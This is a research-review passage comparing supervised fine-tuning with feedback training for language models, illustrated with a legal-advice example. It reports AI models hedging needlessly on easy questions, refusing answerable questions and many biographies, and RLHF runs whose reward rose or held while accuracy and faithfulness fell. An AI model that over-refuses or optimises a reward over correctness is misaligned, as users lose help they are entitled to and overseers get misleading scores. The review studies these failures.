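During SFT the model always continues from text that the demonstrator wrote, but in use it continues from its own text, including its mistakes. If it has mistakenly written "two years" in an answer, the natural continuation is that the period ended on 4 March 2023, and the next sentence may advise the client to give up.

Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for learners that imitate an expert's actions, such as self-driving cars. Suppose an imitator has probability $\varepsilon$ of departing from the expert at each of $H$ steps, and every step from the first departure onward is wrong. A departure at step $t$ spoils $H-t+1$ steps, and adding these up, weighted by their probability, gives an average of about $\varepsilon H^2/2$ spoiled steps. With one departure per 10,000 tokens, a 60-token answer has about 0.18 bad tokens on average, and a 600-token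 answer has about 18, a hundred times as many for ten times the length.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this growth is not inevitable. The older analysis used a loss that counts wrong steps, whereas SFT uses the logarithm of the probability. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$:

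$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{imitator}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

- $J$ is the average score of the answers that the expert or the imitator produces.
- $R$ is the highest total score that one answer can earn.
- $|\Pi|$ is the number of possible models among which training chooses.
- $n$ is the number of demonstrations.

The length $H$ does not appear. If a grader gives the whole answer a mark between 0 and 1, $R$ is 1 and a long answer is no harder to imitate than a short one. If each step can earn a point, $R$ equals $H$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length rather than to its square.

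The proof considers the probability that the expert and the imitator would choose differently at some point in a whole answer. This probability is the same whether one follows the expert's text or the imitator's, because the two texts are identical up to the first difference. A low SFT loss, summed over the whole answer, keeps the probability small, so the imitator rarely departs from the expert's text and has few chances to make further errors after doing so.

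Foster and colleagues also proved that letting the learner question the expert during its own attempts cannot improve on this in general, though they constructed cases where it helps. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to copy but a bad first move is easy to correct with the second, so a learner that gets corrections doesn't need to learn to copy the first move. Legal drafting could be similar, since copying a senior lawyer's way of writing may take far more examples than learning to fix a wrong date.

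Their guarantee requires that the model use the same parameters at every step, as the transformers behind today's chatbots do, and that some setting of those parameters reproduce the expert exactly. If the expert's choices vary, as any lawyer's wording does, the shortfall may shrink more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations.

In experiments by Foster and colleagues, length made little difference for a simulated walking figure or for the Atari game Beamrider. But in a language task, closing a sequence of open brackets in the right order, the imitators did worse as the sequences got longer. The researchers attribute this to the growing complexity of the expert, since longer sequences need a more elaborate network.

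In professional work, the condition most likely to fail is that the model can reproduce the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when it does. If even the best available model differs slightly from the expert, next-token training can settle on a model whose distance from the expert is larger by a factor proportional to the length of the output. Ignoring constants, a distance of 0.001 could become 0.6 over 600 tokens. Any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness. Other methods avoid it in principle, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the growth, even for a simple class of models.

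Rohatgi and colleagues give two ways in which such a mismatch can arise: the expert has information that the learner lacks, or a weak model is learning from a powerful one. A lawyer who writes demonstrations has read the statute and the client's file. A model that sees only the question can't reproduce what the lawyer does with those documents, however its parameters are set. The compounding argument is therefore strong when the documents are missing and much weaker when the prompt includes them. It also covers only learning from demonstrations, and includes no estimate of how much a reward would help.

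### Judging can be easier than writing

Checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one. If legal answers are also easier to check than to write, a grader of modest skill could train a model to write better answers than the grader can. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this difference explains the success of reinforcement learning.

Swamy and colleagues ask why RLHF would work better than training a language model directly on preference pairs. The reward model in RLHF cannot contain more information than the pairs it was trained on, and the answers that the language model then writes add no new human judgements, so direct training should do just as well. They do not accept the usual explanation that practice teaches a learner to recover from mistakes, because a language model can't take back a token unless somebody gives it a way to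 backtrack.

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same model if training finds the exact optimum, if the language model can represent the ideal solution, and if reward models and language models can express the same set of scoring rules. They also analyze a method that treats each demonstration as the winner and one of the model's own answers as the loser, without anybody judging the two. For a simple version of this method, they prove that the average update is identical to that of SFT. The loser's contribution averages out to zero because raising the probability of some of a model's answers must lower that of others. In this setting, the model's own (on-policy) answers therefore add nothing to SFT until somebody judges them.

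Swamy and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference training in practice by training open research models called Pythia to summarise Reddit posts. They used GPT-4o to compare the summaries. One version used DPO on a fixed set of human preferences. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same preferences, had the language model write 25 summaries for each post, and used DPO on new pairs made from the summaries the reward model ranked best and worst. The second version did better, even though the starting model, training method and human data were the same. Its win rate stayed 10 to 12 percentage points ahead when they varied the amount of data.

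Several explanations have been considered, and there is evidence that most of them are incomplete. The remaining explanation is that good rules for judging text are simpler than good rules for writing it, so a network can learn to judge from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among models that do well by some simple rule. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries picked the best of several almost as well as a reward model of the same size as the writer.

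The explanation also leads to a testable prediction that the advantage should disappear if judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. The advantage disappeared when they scored full summaries by ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words match a human-written reference in the same order. A judge who uses that measure needs the reference summary, and anyone who has it could copy it out.

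These experiments compare two forms of preference training, not feedback training with SFT, and Reddit summaries are very different from legal advice. But the ROUGE-L result raises the awkward possibility that, in law, a judge who knows section 12 well enough to mark the answer could have written "six" in the first place.

Judging is easier than writing, but how much easier depends on what is being checked. Anyone with a database can confirm in seconds that a case exists, that its name matches its reference number, or that a quotation appears in the judgment. Writing is much harder because the writer has to find a case that both exists and helps the client. A date calculation, such as adding six years to 4 March 2021, is as easy to check as a case's existence. Checking whether a case supports a statement takes longer because someone has to read the case, but it is still less work than finding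 one. The test with planted citation errors showed that this check should not yet be left to a machine.

Judging whether an argument is sound is nearly as hard as writing it. Suppose Norland's parliament had shortened the period for sales of machinery in 2023. Nothing in the six-year answer would reveal this. A judge could discover it only by researching the law, which is most of the work of writing the answer. Missing exceptions and better counterarguments are hard to notice for the same reason.

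A rubric still requires an expert to research the question, but only once, after which a cheaper grader can mark any number of attempts. The expert could have written a demonstration with the same effort, but a demonstration rewards one particular wording, while a rubric accepts any wording that gets the law right. Without the expert's research, a reward built only from the easy checks would train a model to cite real cases and quote them accurately, but not to make sure the cases support the point.

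### The demonstrator as a ceiling

Verma (2026) argues in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, that a model trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrator. Verma's example is a model that learned to use a search engine from thousands of expert traces. In many of them, the expert got poor results and tried a better query before answering. The model copied the format well, but on a real question it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

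Verma concludes that the model had learned what searching looks like but not when to search again. Verma thinks more traces would not have solved this, because the decision depends on the question and the results, and nobody can demonstrate every combination. It is plausible that a model may copy the form of a decision without the judgement behind it, and this is similar to the argument about routine tokens. The separate claim that the demonstrator sets an upper limit is false as a general rule.

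In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a counterexample in chess. They trained small transformers to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to a set limit. The models saw the text of the games, but not the ratings or the board. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 each reached a rating of about 1500.

They did this only at low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable option nearly every time. At the normal setting, a perfect imitator of many players picks moves in the same proportions as they do, so its average result is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's. At low temperature, the model in effect takes a majority vote among the players. If each player blunders in a different way, the good move still gets the most votes. Similarly, if three lawyers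 each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority answer is right 78 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can gain from imitating specialists in different fields. If each expert is reliable in one field and guesses at random elsewhere, the vote favours the experts who know the field. A model that imitates tax lawyers and employment lawyers could beat both groups on a mixed exam without feedback training.

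The vote fails when the demonstrators make the same mistake. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues link this to less variety in its data. Lawyers share textbooks, templates and out-of-date summaries, so their errors may be much less independent than those of chess beginners. In the Norland example, the model started with a probability of 0.6 on "two" and 0.2 on "six", so a low temperature would turn an answer that is usually wrong into one that is almost always wrong. An obscure point may also appear in only one demonstration, in which case no others can correct a mistake in it.

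Feedback training also has limits. It can reward an answer that no demonstrator would have written, but only if the judge recognises it as better. Verma reports a run in which the training score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The base model is another limit. In Verma's measurements, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two percentage points, but the share of questions that the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Training had therefore mostly made the model more reliable at things it could already do.

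## Experiments on supervised fine-tuning alone

Researchers have tested these arguments by fine-tuning models on demonstrations and measuring what changed. Early experiments compared how good the answers looked with how often they were right. Later ones controlled which facts the demonstrations contained. This helps separate the effect of imitation itself from the effect of imitating unsuitable examples.

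### Copying ChatGPT

In 2023 several groups trained open models on answers collected from ChatGPT, and many reported that the copies were nearly as good as the original. Vicuna's developers, for example, put their model at 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building their own copies. They fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of data. Most of the data came from some 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, and the rest came from a research collection and from ChatGPT bots on Discord.

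About 70 crowdworkers then compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which answer came from which model. They rated about 70 per cent of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Adding more training data soon stopped improving these ratings. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends.

The results on factual tests were very different. Training on general ChatGPT data did not improve the models' scores on exam questions, programming problems or Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers, and some scores fell. ChatGPT itself scored 31 on Natural Questions.

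| Model | Before SFT | After SFT on general ChatGPT answers | After SFT on short factual questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Meanwhile, the copies' style moved steadily towards ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues measured this by comparing each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. Since ChatGPT's own answers to a prompt vary, they used the similarity between two of them as a rough upper limit.

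| Measure | LLaMA before SFT | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

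The model trained to copy ChatGPT picked up its authoritative tone first, and 20 million tokens of training data were enough to match it. In one example, the researchers asked how actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, improve on the older REINFORCE algorithm. The copy's answer had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but it was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

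The drop on Natural Questions is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that has learned to write chatty paragraphs may do badly on a test that requires a few exact words, even if it knows as much as before, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict of this kind. The last column of the first table supports this. They fine-tuned that version on only 6,000 short questions and answers generated by ChatGPT, and the 13-billion-parameter model closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. A set that small can't have contained most of the answers in the test. It probably taught the model to give facts it already knew in the form the test required.

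SFT on general ChatGPT answers seems to have made the models much more convincing but not more accurate, while using a larger base model did improve accuracy. The researchers left coding questions out of the human comparison because crowdworkers could not judge them reliably. Crowdworkers' judgments may be just as unreliable for any other answer that takes expertise to check.

### A thousand chosen examples

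In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) drew a more optimistic conclusion from a similar observation. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, a few good demonstrations should be enough.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, 750 of which came from online sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote most of the others themselves, answering their own prompts in a uniform, helpful tone. Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43 per cent of the time against GPT-4, 58 per cent against Google's Bard and 65 per cent against OpenAI's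 DaVinci003, which had been through RLHF.

When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers stayed flat. Training on more varied prompts or better answers did raise the ratings. The SFT loss was a poor guide to quality. As training went on, LIMA got worse at predicting unseen Stack Exchange answers, yet ChatGPT rated LIMA's own answers more highly. The researchers therefore chose the final version by reading its answers to 50 prompts.

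None of these ratings measured correctness directly. The crowdworkers chose the better answer or said that neither was better, and ChatGPT graded helpfulness on a six-point scale. The researchers also read 50 answers and rated half of them excellent, but they were judging whether each answer met the requirements of the prompt. Many of the prompts asked for advice or creative writing, for which correctness is hardly relevant. The main results include no factual benchmark.

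Such ratings can miss factual errors like the one in a sample conversation from the paper. LIMA at first correctly credits Neil Armstrong with the first step on the Moon. A few turns later, despite having the right fact available, it writes in a longer and more vivid version that "Buzz Aldrin stepped foot on the Moon followed by Neil Armstrong".

The choice of demonstrations also affects more than style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of the task itself and got much better results than with LIMA's 1,000 general examples, both on school mathematics and on questions that need several steps. LIMA is good evidence that a small amount of SFT can produce a pleasant assistant, but it provides little evidence about whether a lawyer could rely on one.

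### Teaching facts the model does not know

Schulman had warned that demonstrations containing unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this. They first checked which facts PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, could recall, using short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They collected 170 answers to each question, varying the examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. The model gave no right answer to 36 per cent of the questions.

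The researchers then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy had fallen. When half the facts in the training set were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent.

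A simple formula described most of the variation in accuracy across all the runs:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown facts and the model learns all of them, the last term subtracts about 4.2 points, which matches the fall above. The damage also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

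The model reached its highest accuracy, 43.6 per cent, when trained only on facts it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Training only on facts it always got right gave 40.5 per cent. SFT seems to have taught the model to retrieve half-remembered facts more reliably. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learns more than style from SFT, contrary to the strong form of LIMA's hypothesis.

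They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 59 per cent of the test questions and got 62 per cent of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong before. This would be a good trade for a lawyer, although the model now declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

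It is less clear that guessing explains the damage. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. As the smallest Qwen model learned 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on facts that it had known before training, and that were not in the training set, fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 78 per cent. When they trained it only on known facts, its accuracy stayed at 96 per cent.

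Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model made-up facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points and the codes by at most 4. Both should have done similar harm if SFT were simply teaching the model to answer without knowing. The researchers conclude that new facts overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

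This doesn't refute Schulman, because the test used questions the model could answer before training and so measured only forgetting. A model that forgot nothing could still become more willing to invent answers to questions it never knew. But the result does suggest a problem with using SFT to teach a model the law of a new jurisdiction. Limitation statutes resemble one another at least as closely as city names do, so a model taught Norland's six-year period could wrongly give it for another jurisdiction.

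Much of the forgetting was avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues froze a copy of the model after one pass over the known facts, then added a penalty to the SFT loss when the model's probabilities moved away from the copy's. This method, called self-distillation, cut the drop in accuracy from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. They also tried it on 15,000 ordinary demonstrations from the public Alpaca dataset, using another language model to judge the answers.

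| Training on Alpaca | How often the judge preferred the model's answers | Accuracy on facts known before training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| SFT with self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |

Standard SFT made the answers more attractive but slightly less accurate. With the penalty, both attractiveness and accuracy improved, although nobody judged the model's answers during training.

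### Human answers and false biographies

Professional answers are often long, which gives a model more chances to go beyond what it knows. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied this with biographies. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 instructions and human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection. They then asked it to write biographies of 183 people and scored them with FActScore, which automatically splits a text into separate claims and calculates the share that a reference source supports.

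| Training | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (five examples in the prompt) | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| SFT on human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| SFT on human answers, then standard DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Factuality-aware SFT and DPO | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

SFT on human answers lowered the score from 53.1 to 44.7. The fine-tuned model gave more correct facts than before, but it wrote much longer biographies and the number of false claims doubled. A reader who wanted as much information as possible might still prefer the longer biographies, but not one who had to rely on every sentence.

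A preliminary experiment with a smaller Llama 2 suggests that unfamiliar content is one cause. Lin and colleagues gave the base model a search engine, which raised the accuracy score of its biographies from 39.1 to 55.4. They then fine-tuned the same model on these more accurate biographies and tested it without the search engine. It scored 35.7, lower than the 37.9 it reached after training on biographies it had written without help.

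Factuality-aware SFT applies this lesson to general instructions. A model sorts the instructions into those that need facts and those that don't. If an instruction doesn't need facts, such as one asking for a story about a pig who goes to the Moon, the trainers keep the human answer. If it does, such as one asking for a brief history of coffee, they show the base model five similar instructions with human answers, have it write ten answers, and use those as demonstrations. The method recovered a little over half of the lost score without making the model worse at following instructions. It also helped on factual questions from a general test set but made no difference on a third set.

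In the standard DPO stage, the SFT model graded its own answers for how well they followed the instructions, and the researchers made preference pairs from the grades. A GPT-4 judge preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 73 per cent of the time, but false claims rose from 26.8 to 35.0 per biography. The reward favoured long, detailed answers. The factuality-aware version added pairs chosen by a separate reward model, which split each answer into claims and checked them against retrieved documents. To keep factuality from conflicting with instruction following, the researchers dropped pairs in which one answer followed the instructions much better than the other.

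The complete FLAME method scored 47.9, compared with 42.3 for standard SFT and DPO, and the judge rated its answers about as highly. It gave many more correct facts than the untrained model, but a smaller share of its claims were correct.

Preference pairs can also make a mismatch much worse. In the preliminary experiment, Lin and colleagues tried DPO with the search-assisted biographies as winners and the model's own as losers. The score fell to 23.5, the lowest of any version and worse than SFT on the same search-assisted biographies. When both answers came from the model and FActScore picked the winner, the score rose to 41.6. Every search-assisted winner contained details that were new to the model, so DPO may have trained it to supply more such details.

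### Fitting the demonstrations to the model

FLAME relies on the model's own answers being limited to what it knows, but base models hallucinate too, and training on those answers may reinforce the errors. In *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026), the researchers start from the human answer instead and remove whatever the base model can't recall. They call the method Recall Rewrite, and it works as follows:

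1. A stronger model splits the demonstration into claims and picks out those that require knowledge.
2. It writes five differently worded questions about each of these claims. For the Norland answer, one might be "How long does a buyer in Norland have to sue on a written contract?"
3. The base model answers each question twice, and the stronger model compares the answers with the claim.
4. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produced an answer that supports it and no more than two produced one that contradicts it.
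5. The stronger model rewrites the demonstration without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it writes a refusal.

Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,468 Open Assistant examples. About 79 per cent of the claims that required knowledge counted as known for Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on the original and the rewritten sets, then asked it about 500 varied subjects from the WildHalu test and for biographies of 500 people.

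| Training of Qwen 3 4B | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 76.6% | 2 | 36.0% | 4 |
| SFT on FLAME-style data | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 55 | 56.2% | 252 |

The percentages exclude refusals. FLAME's approach to SFT gave no improvement here, which suggests that its success depends on the base model. Recall Rewrite did much better, but the model trained with it refused to write half the biographies. That model's FActScore for biographies rose from 34.1 to 76.4, which overstates the improvement because FActScore counts a refusal as fully supported.

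The number of claims is more informative. Calculating from the published totals, unsupported claims in the biographies fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims fell from about 5,100 to 2,600. The biographies that the model did write still averaged about ten supported claims each, but unsupported claims fell from 18 to 8. Part of that improvement comes from leaving out obscure people, since the model mostly refused to write about people on whom the standard model hallucinated.

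The model correctly refused more unanswerable questions about invented things. For one set of invented concepts, its refusal rate on such questions rose from 44 to 66 per cent. It also refused more answerable questions and some requests for creative writing. Its general ability in mathematics, coding and following instructions hardly changed.

OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, showed similar but smaller gains. The share of supported claims rose from 77.9 to 82.7 per cent on WildHalu and from 37.3 to 47.3 per cent in biographies. The official OLMo model, after its own SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, reached 78.5 and 51.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on better-matched demonstrations therefore scored higher than the full sequence on WildHalu but lower on biographies. The comparison is only rough because the two models had different training data.

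Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the training set directly, keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. With only known claims, 51.8 per cent of the claims in Qwen's biographies were supported. This fell to 39.5 per cent with half known and half unknown claims, and to 39.1 per cent with only unknown claims. If the harm were proportional to the number of unknown claims, the last two figures should have been further apart.

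The refusals may explain the pattern. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but the model refused to write 214 biographies after training on known claims only, 13 after training on the even mix, and 4 after training on unknown claims only. When the training examples always answer from what the model knows and refuse otherwise, the model has a consistent rule to learn. Even a moderate number of examples that break the rule may keep the model from learning it.

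### Examples that SFT fails to learn

A model may also fail to learn some of its demonstrations. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and OLMo 2 models until the loss levelled off, then tested them on their own training examples. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question with the original answer as the correct option. For an average of 15.3 per cent of the examples across ten datasets, the models chose the correct option in fewer than a fifth of repeated attempts.

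These failures are surprising because choosing the right option should be easier than writing the answer. They fit the argument that an average over all tokens can hide errors on the few that matter. Xue and colleagues trace them to five causes: the base model lacks the necessary background, its prior learning conflicts with the demonstrations, the demonstrations contradict each other, training on later examples overwrites what the model learned from earlier ones, or training is too short for rare and complex cases.

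To test the first cause, the researchers identified facts the base model lacked, collected documents about them, and trained the model on those documents mixed with general text before repeating SFT. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial benchmarks rose by 9.4 to 14.1 per cent, including 12.5 per cent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Extra passes of SFT alone made little difference. Remedies for the other causes generally produced gains of one to three points.

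This complicates the advice to remove unfamiliar facts from demonstrations. If a legal model has never learned Norland's limitation periods, deleting them from its demonstrations won't help it answer questions about them. It will either refuse or need to get the statute another way, such as through more pretraining or from the prompt.

### When the source is in the prompt

Policy briefs, which summarise scientific papers for politicians and officials, are a good test of this because the writer works from a document. *SCI2POL* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) searched 5.6 million policy documents for those centred on a particular paper and collected 639 pairs of papers and briefs. OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the briefs in the style of expert examples. The researchers then fine-tuned three instruction-trained models and tested them on 18 tasks.

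| Model | Summarising passages | Writing from the full paper | Checking claims against sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4 → 78.3 | 65.8 → 77.6 | 76.3 → 80.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.8 → 84.2 | 77.3 → 78.6 | 82.5 → 82.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.6 → 86.4 | 84.8 → 81.5 | 84.3 → 84.1 |

Every model's average score across all the tasks rose, and the largest model overtook GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training data captured policy-relevant reasoning, which would go beyond style. The scoring gives this some support, because the judge considered accuracy and coverage as well as clarity in summaries, and in complete briefs it penalised numbers and causal claims that the paper did not support.

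But the judge was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its scores reflect both substance and presentation. The style examples for the training set also came from the benchmark's collection of expert briefs, so a model that had learned only their tone and structure could have gained points. The claim-checking tasks have definite answers, and style is less likely to raise scores on them. On these tasks, the smallest model improved by about four points and the two larger ones did not improve. The largest model also got worse at writing from the full paper.

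The small Llama model's gains are the best evidence here that SFT can improve substance, because the model improved at both writing and checking. The mismatch argument also implies that such gains should occur when the prompt contains the source.

### How much is imitation and how much is mismatch

The FLAME biographies allow a rough estimate of where false claims come from. After SFT on human answers, each biography contained an average of 26.8 false claims, compared with 13.5 for the base model, so about half the total can be attributed to gaps in the model's knowledge. Better-matched demonstrations removed another 7.3, or about a quarter. The remaining quarter appeared after SFT and persisted with the better-matched demonstrations, perhaps because the answers were still longer than the base model's or because some of the new demonstrations contained errors. These proportions apply to one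 model and one task, and would differ for a model that knew more or wrote less.

Imitation itself is therefore less to blame than the slogan "style, not content" suggests. SFT on known facts did not cause forgetting, demonstrations of abstention taught models to abstain, and a penalty on the loss prevented most of the damage from new facts. In each case the model was still learning to copy answers. The more serious weakness is the mismatch Schulman described, in which an excellent expert answer can teach a model to make things up.

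Avoiding this problem usually means grading the model's own answers, as Gekhman and colleagues and Becker and colleagues both did, so their remedies already include an element of feedback training. Self-distillation comes closest to an exception because its penalty requires no grades. But it protects what the model already knows and would not correct an error such as a wrong limitation period.

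## Experiments comparing supervised fine-tuning with feedback training

Several groups have tested what feedback training adds to SFT. They trained a model with SFT, trained it further using judgements of its answers, and gave both versions the same questions. Depending on the experiment, the judgements came from hired contractors, exam answer keys or other language models. The version with feedback training usually did better, but the gains varied a great deal.

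### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 in three sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote demonstrations for SFT, which used about 13,000 prompts. To train the reward model, they ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, and only the reward model scored the answers.

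On new prompts, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73 per cent of the time. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. The paper's more famous result is that people preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times its size. That comparison can't show what RLHF added to SFT, because GPT-3 was trained with neither.

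In closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text, the answer should contain only information from the prompt. For these tasks, the contractors also marked answers in which a model had made something up. The paper gives a rate of 21 per cent for InstructGPT and 41 per cent for GPT-3, but shows the SFT model only in a chart. OpenAI's blog post announcing the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), has a table that includes SFT. OpenAI's figures combine all three model sizes.

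| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Answer appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

On closed-domain tasks, RLHF made InstructGPT hallucinate more than twice as often as SFT alone. The post puts the rate at 17 per cent and the paper at 21, perhaps because OpenAI grouped the model versions differently, but both figures are well above the SFT rate.

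The result is the opposite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. RLHF doubled the score, while SFT left it slightly below GPT-3's. So RLHF made the models better at avoiding common falsehoods but worse at keeping to a text in the prompt. The second effect is more worrying for a lawyer, because summarising a judgment or applying a statute supplied in the prompt is a closed-domain task.

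The contractors' instructions may explain part of this. When they ranked answers for training, they put helpfulness to the user first. OpenAI didn't tell them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first until the final evaluation. A reward model fitted to the earlier rankings could easily give a higher score to a summary that adds an unsupported detail.

The SFT model may also have written shorter summaries, which leave less room for invented details. In a separate test of toxic language, its answers were the least toxic but also the least preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that they may have been very short or degenerate. In the FLAME experiments, too, standard preference training made biographies longer and less accurate. Counting hallucinations per claim instead of per answer would help separate these explanations.

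Feedback training also gave InstructGPT an unwanted habit of hedging on easy questions. The researchers suspect this is because OpenAI had told the contractors to reward "epistemic humility". When they asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. To help a lawyer, the reward would have to favor abstaining when an answer is likely to be wrong, rather than merely sounding uncertain.

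### When the rules change

The contractors' preferences depended on both style and substance. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) avoided this problem by using tasks that a program can check. In one, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the other, the model had to find a route through city streets, using compass directions in training and instructions such as "left" and "right" in the test.

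The researchers started from one SFT version of the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision and continued training it with either more SFT or reinforcement learning. With text-only input, accuracy under the changed rules was as follows.

| Task | At the start | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Route finding, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

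More SFT made the model worse on both tasks, and it lost nearly all of its route-finding ability. A model could make the same mistake in legal work if a legislature shortened a limitation period after the model was trained. If the prompt included the amended section and the model still answered "six years", it would be applying the old rule, as the SFT model did when it kept counting a king as 10.

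*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes the general conclusion and attributes much of the failure to demonstrations that all had the same instructions. A model can fit such data without learning to read the rule, since the rule never changes. When the researchers varied the instructions and used demonstrations that spelled out the reasoning steps, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the card game and the puzzle game Sokoban.

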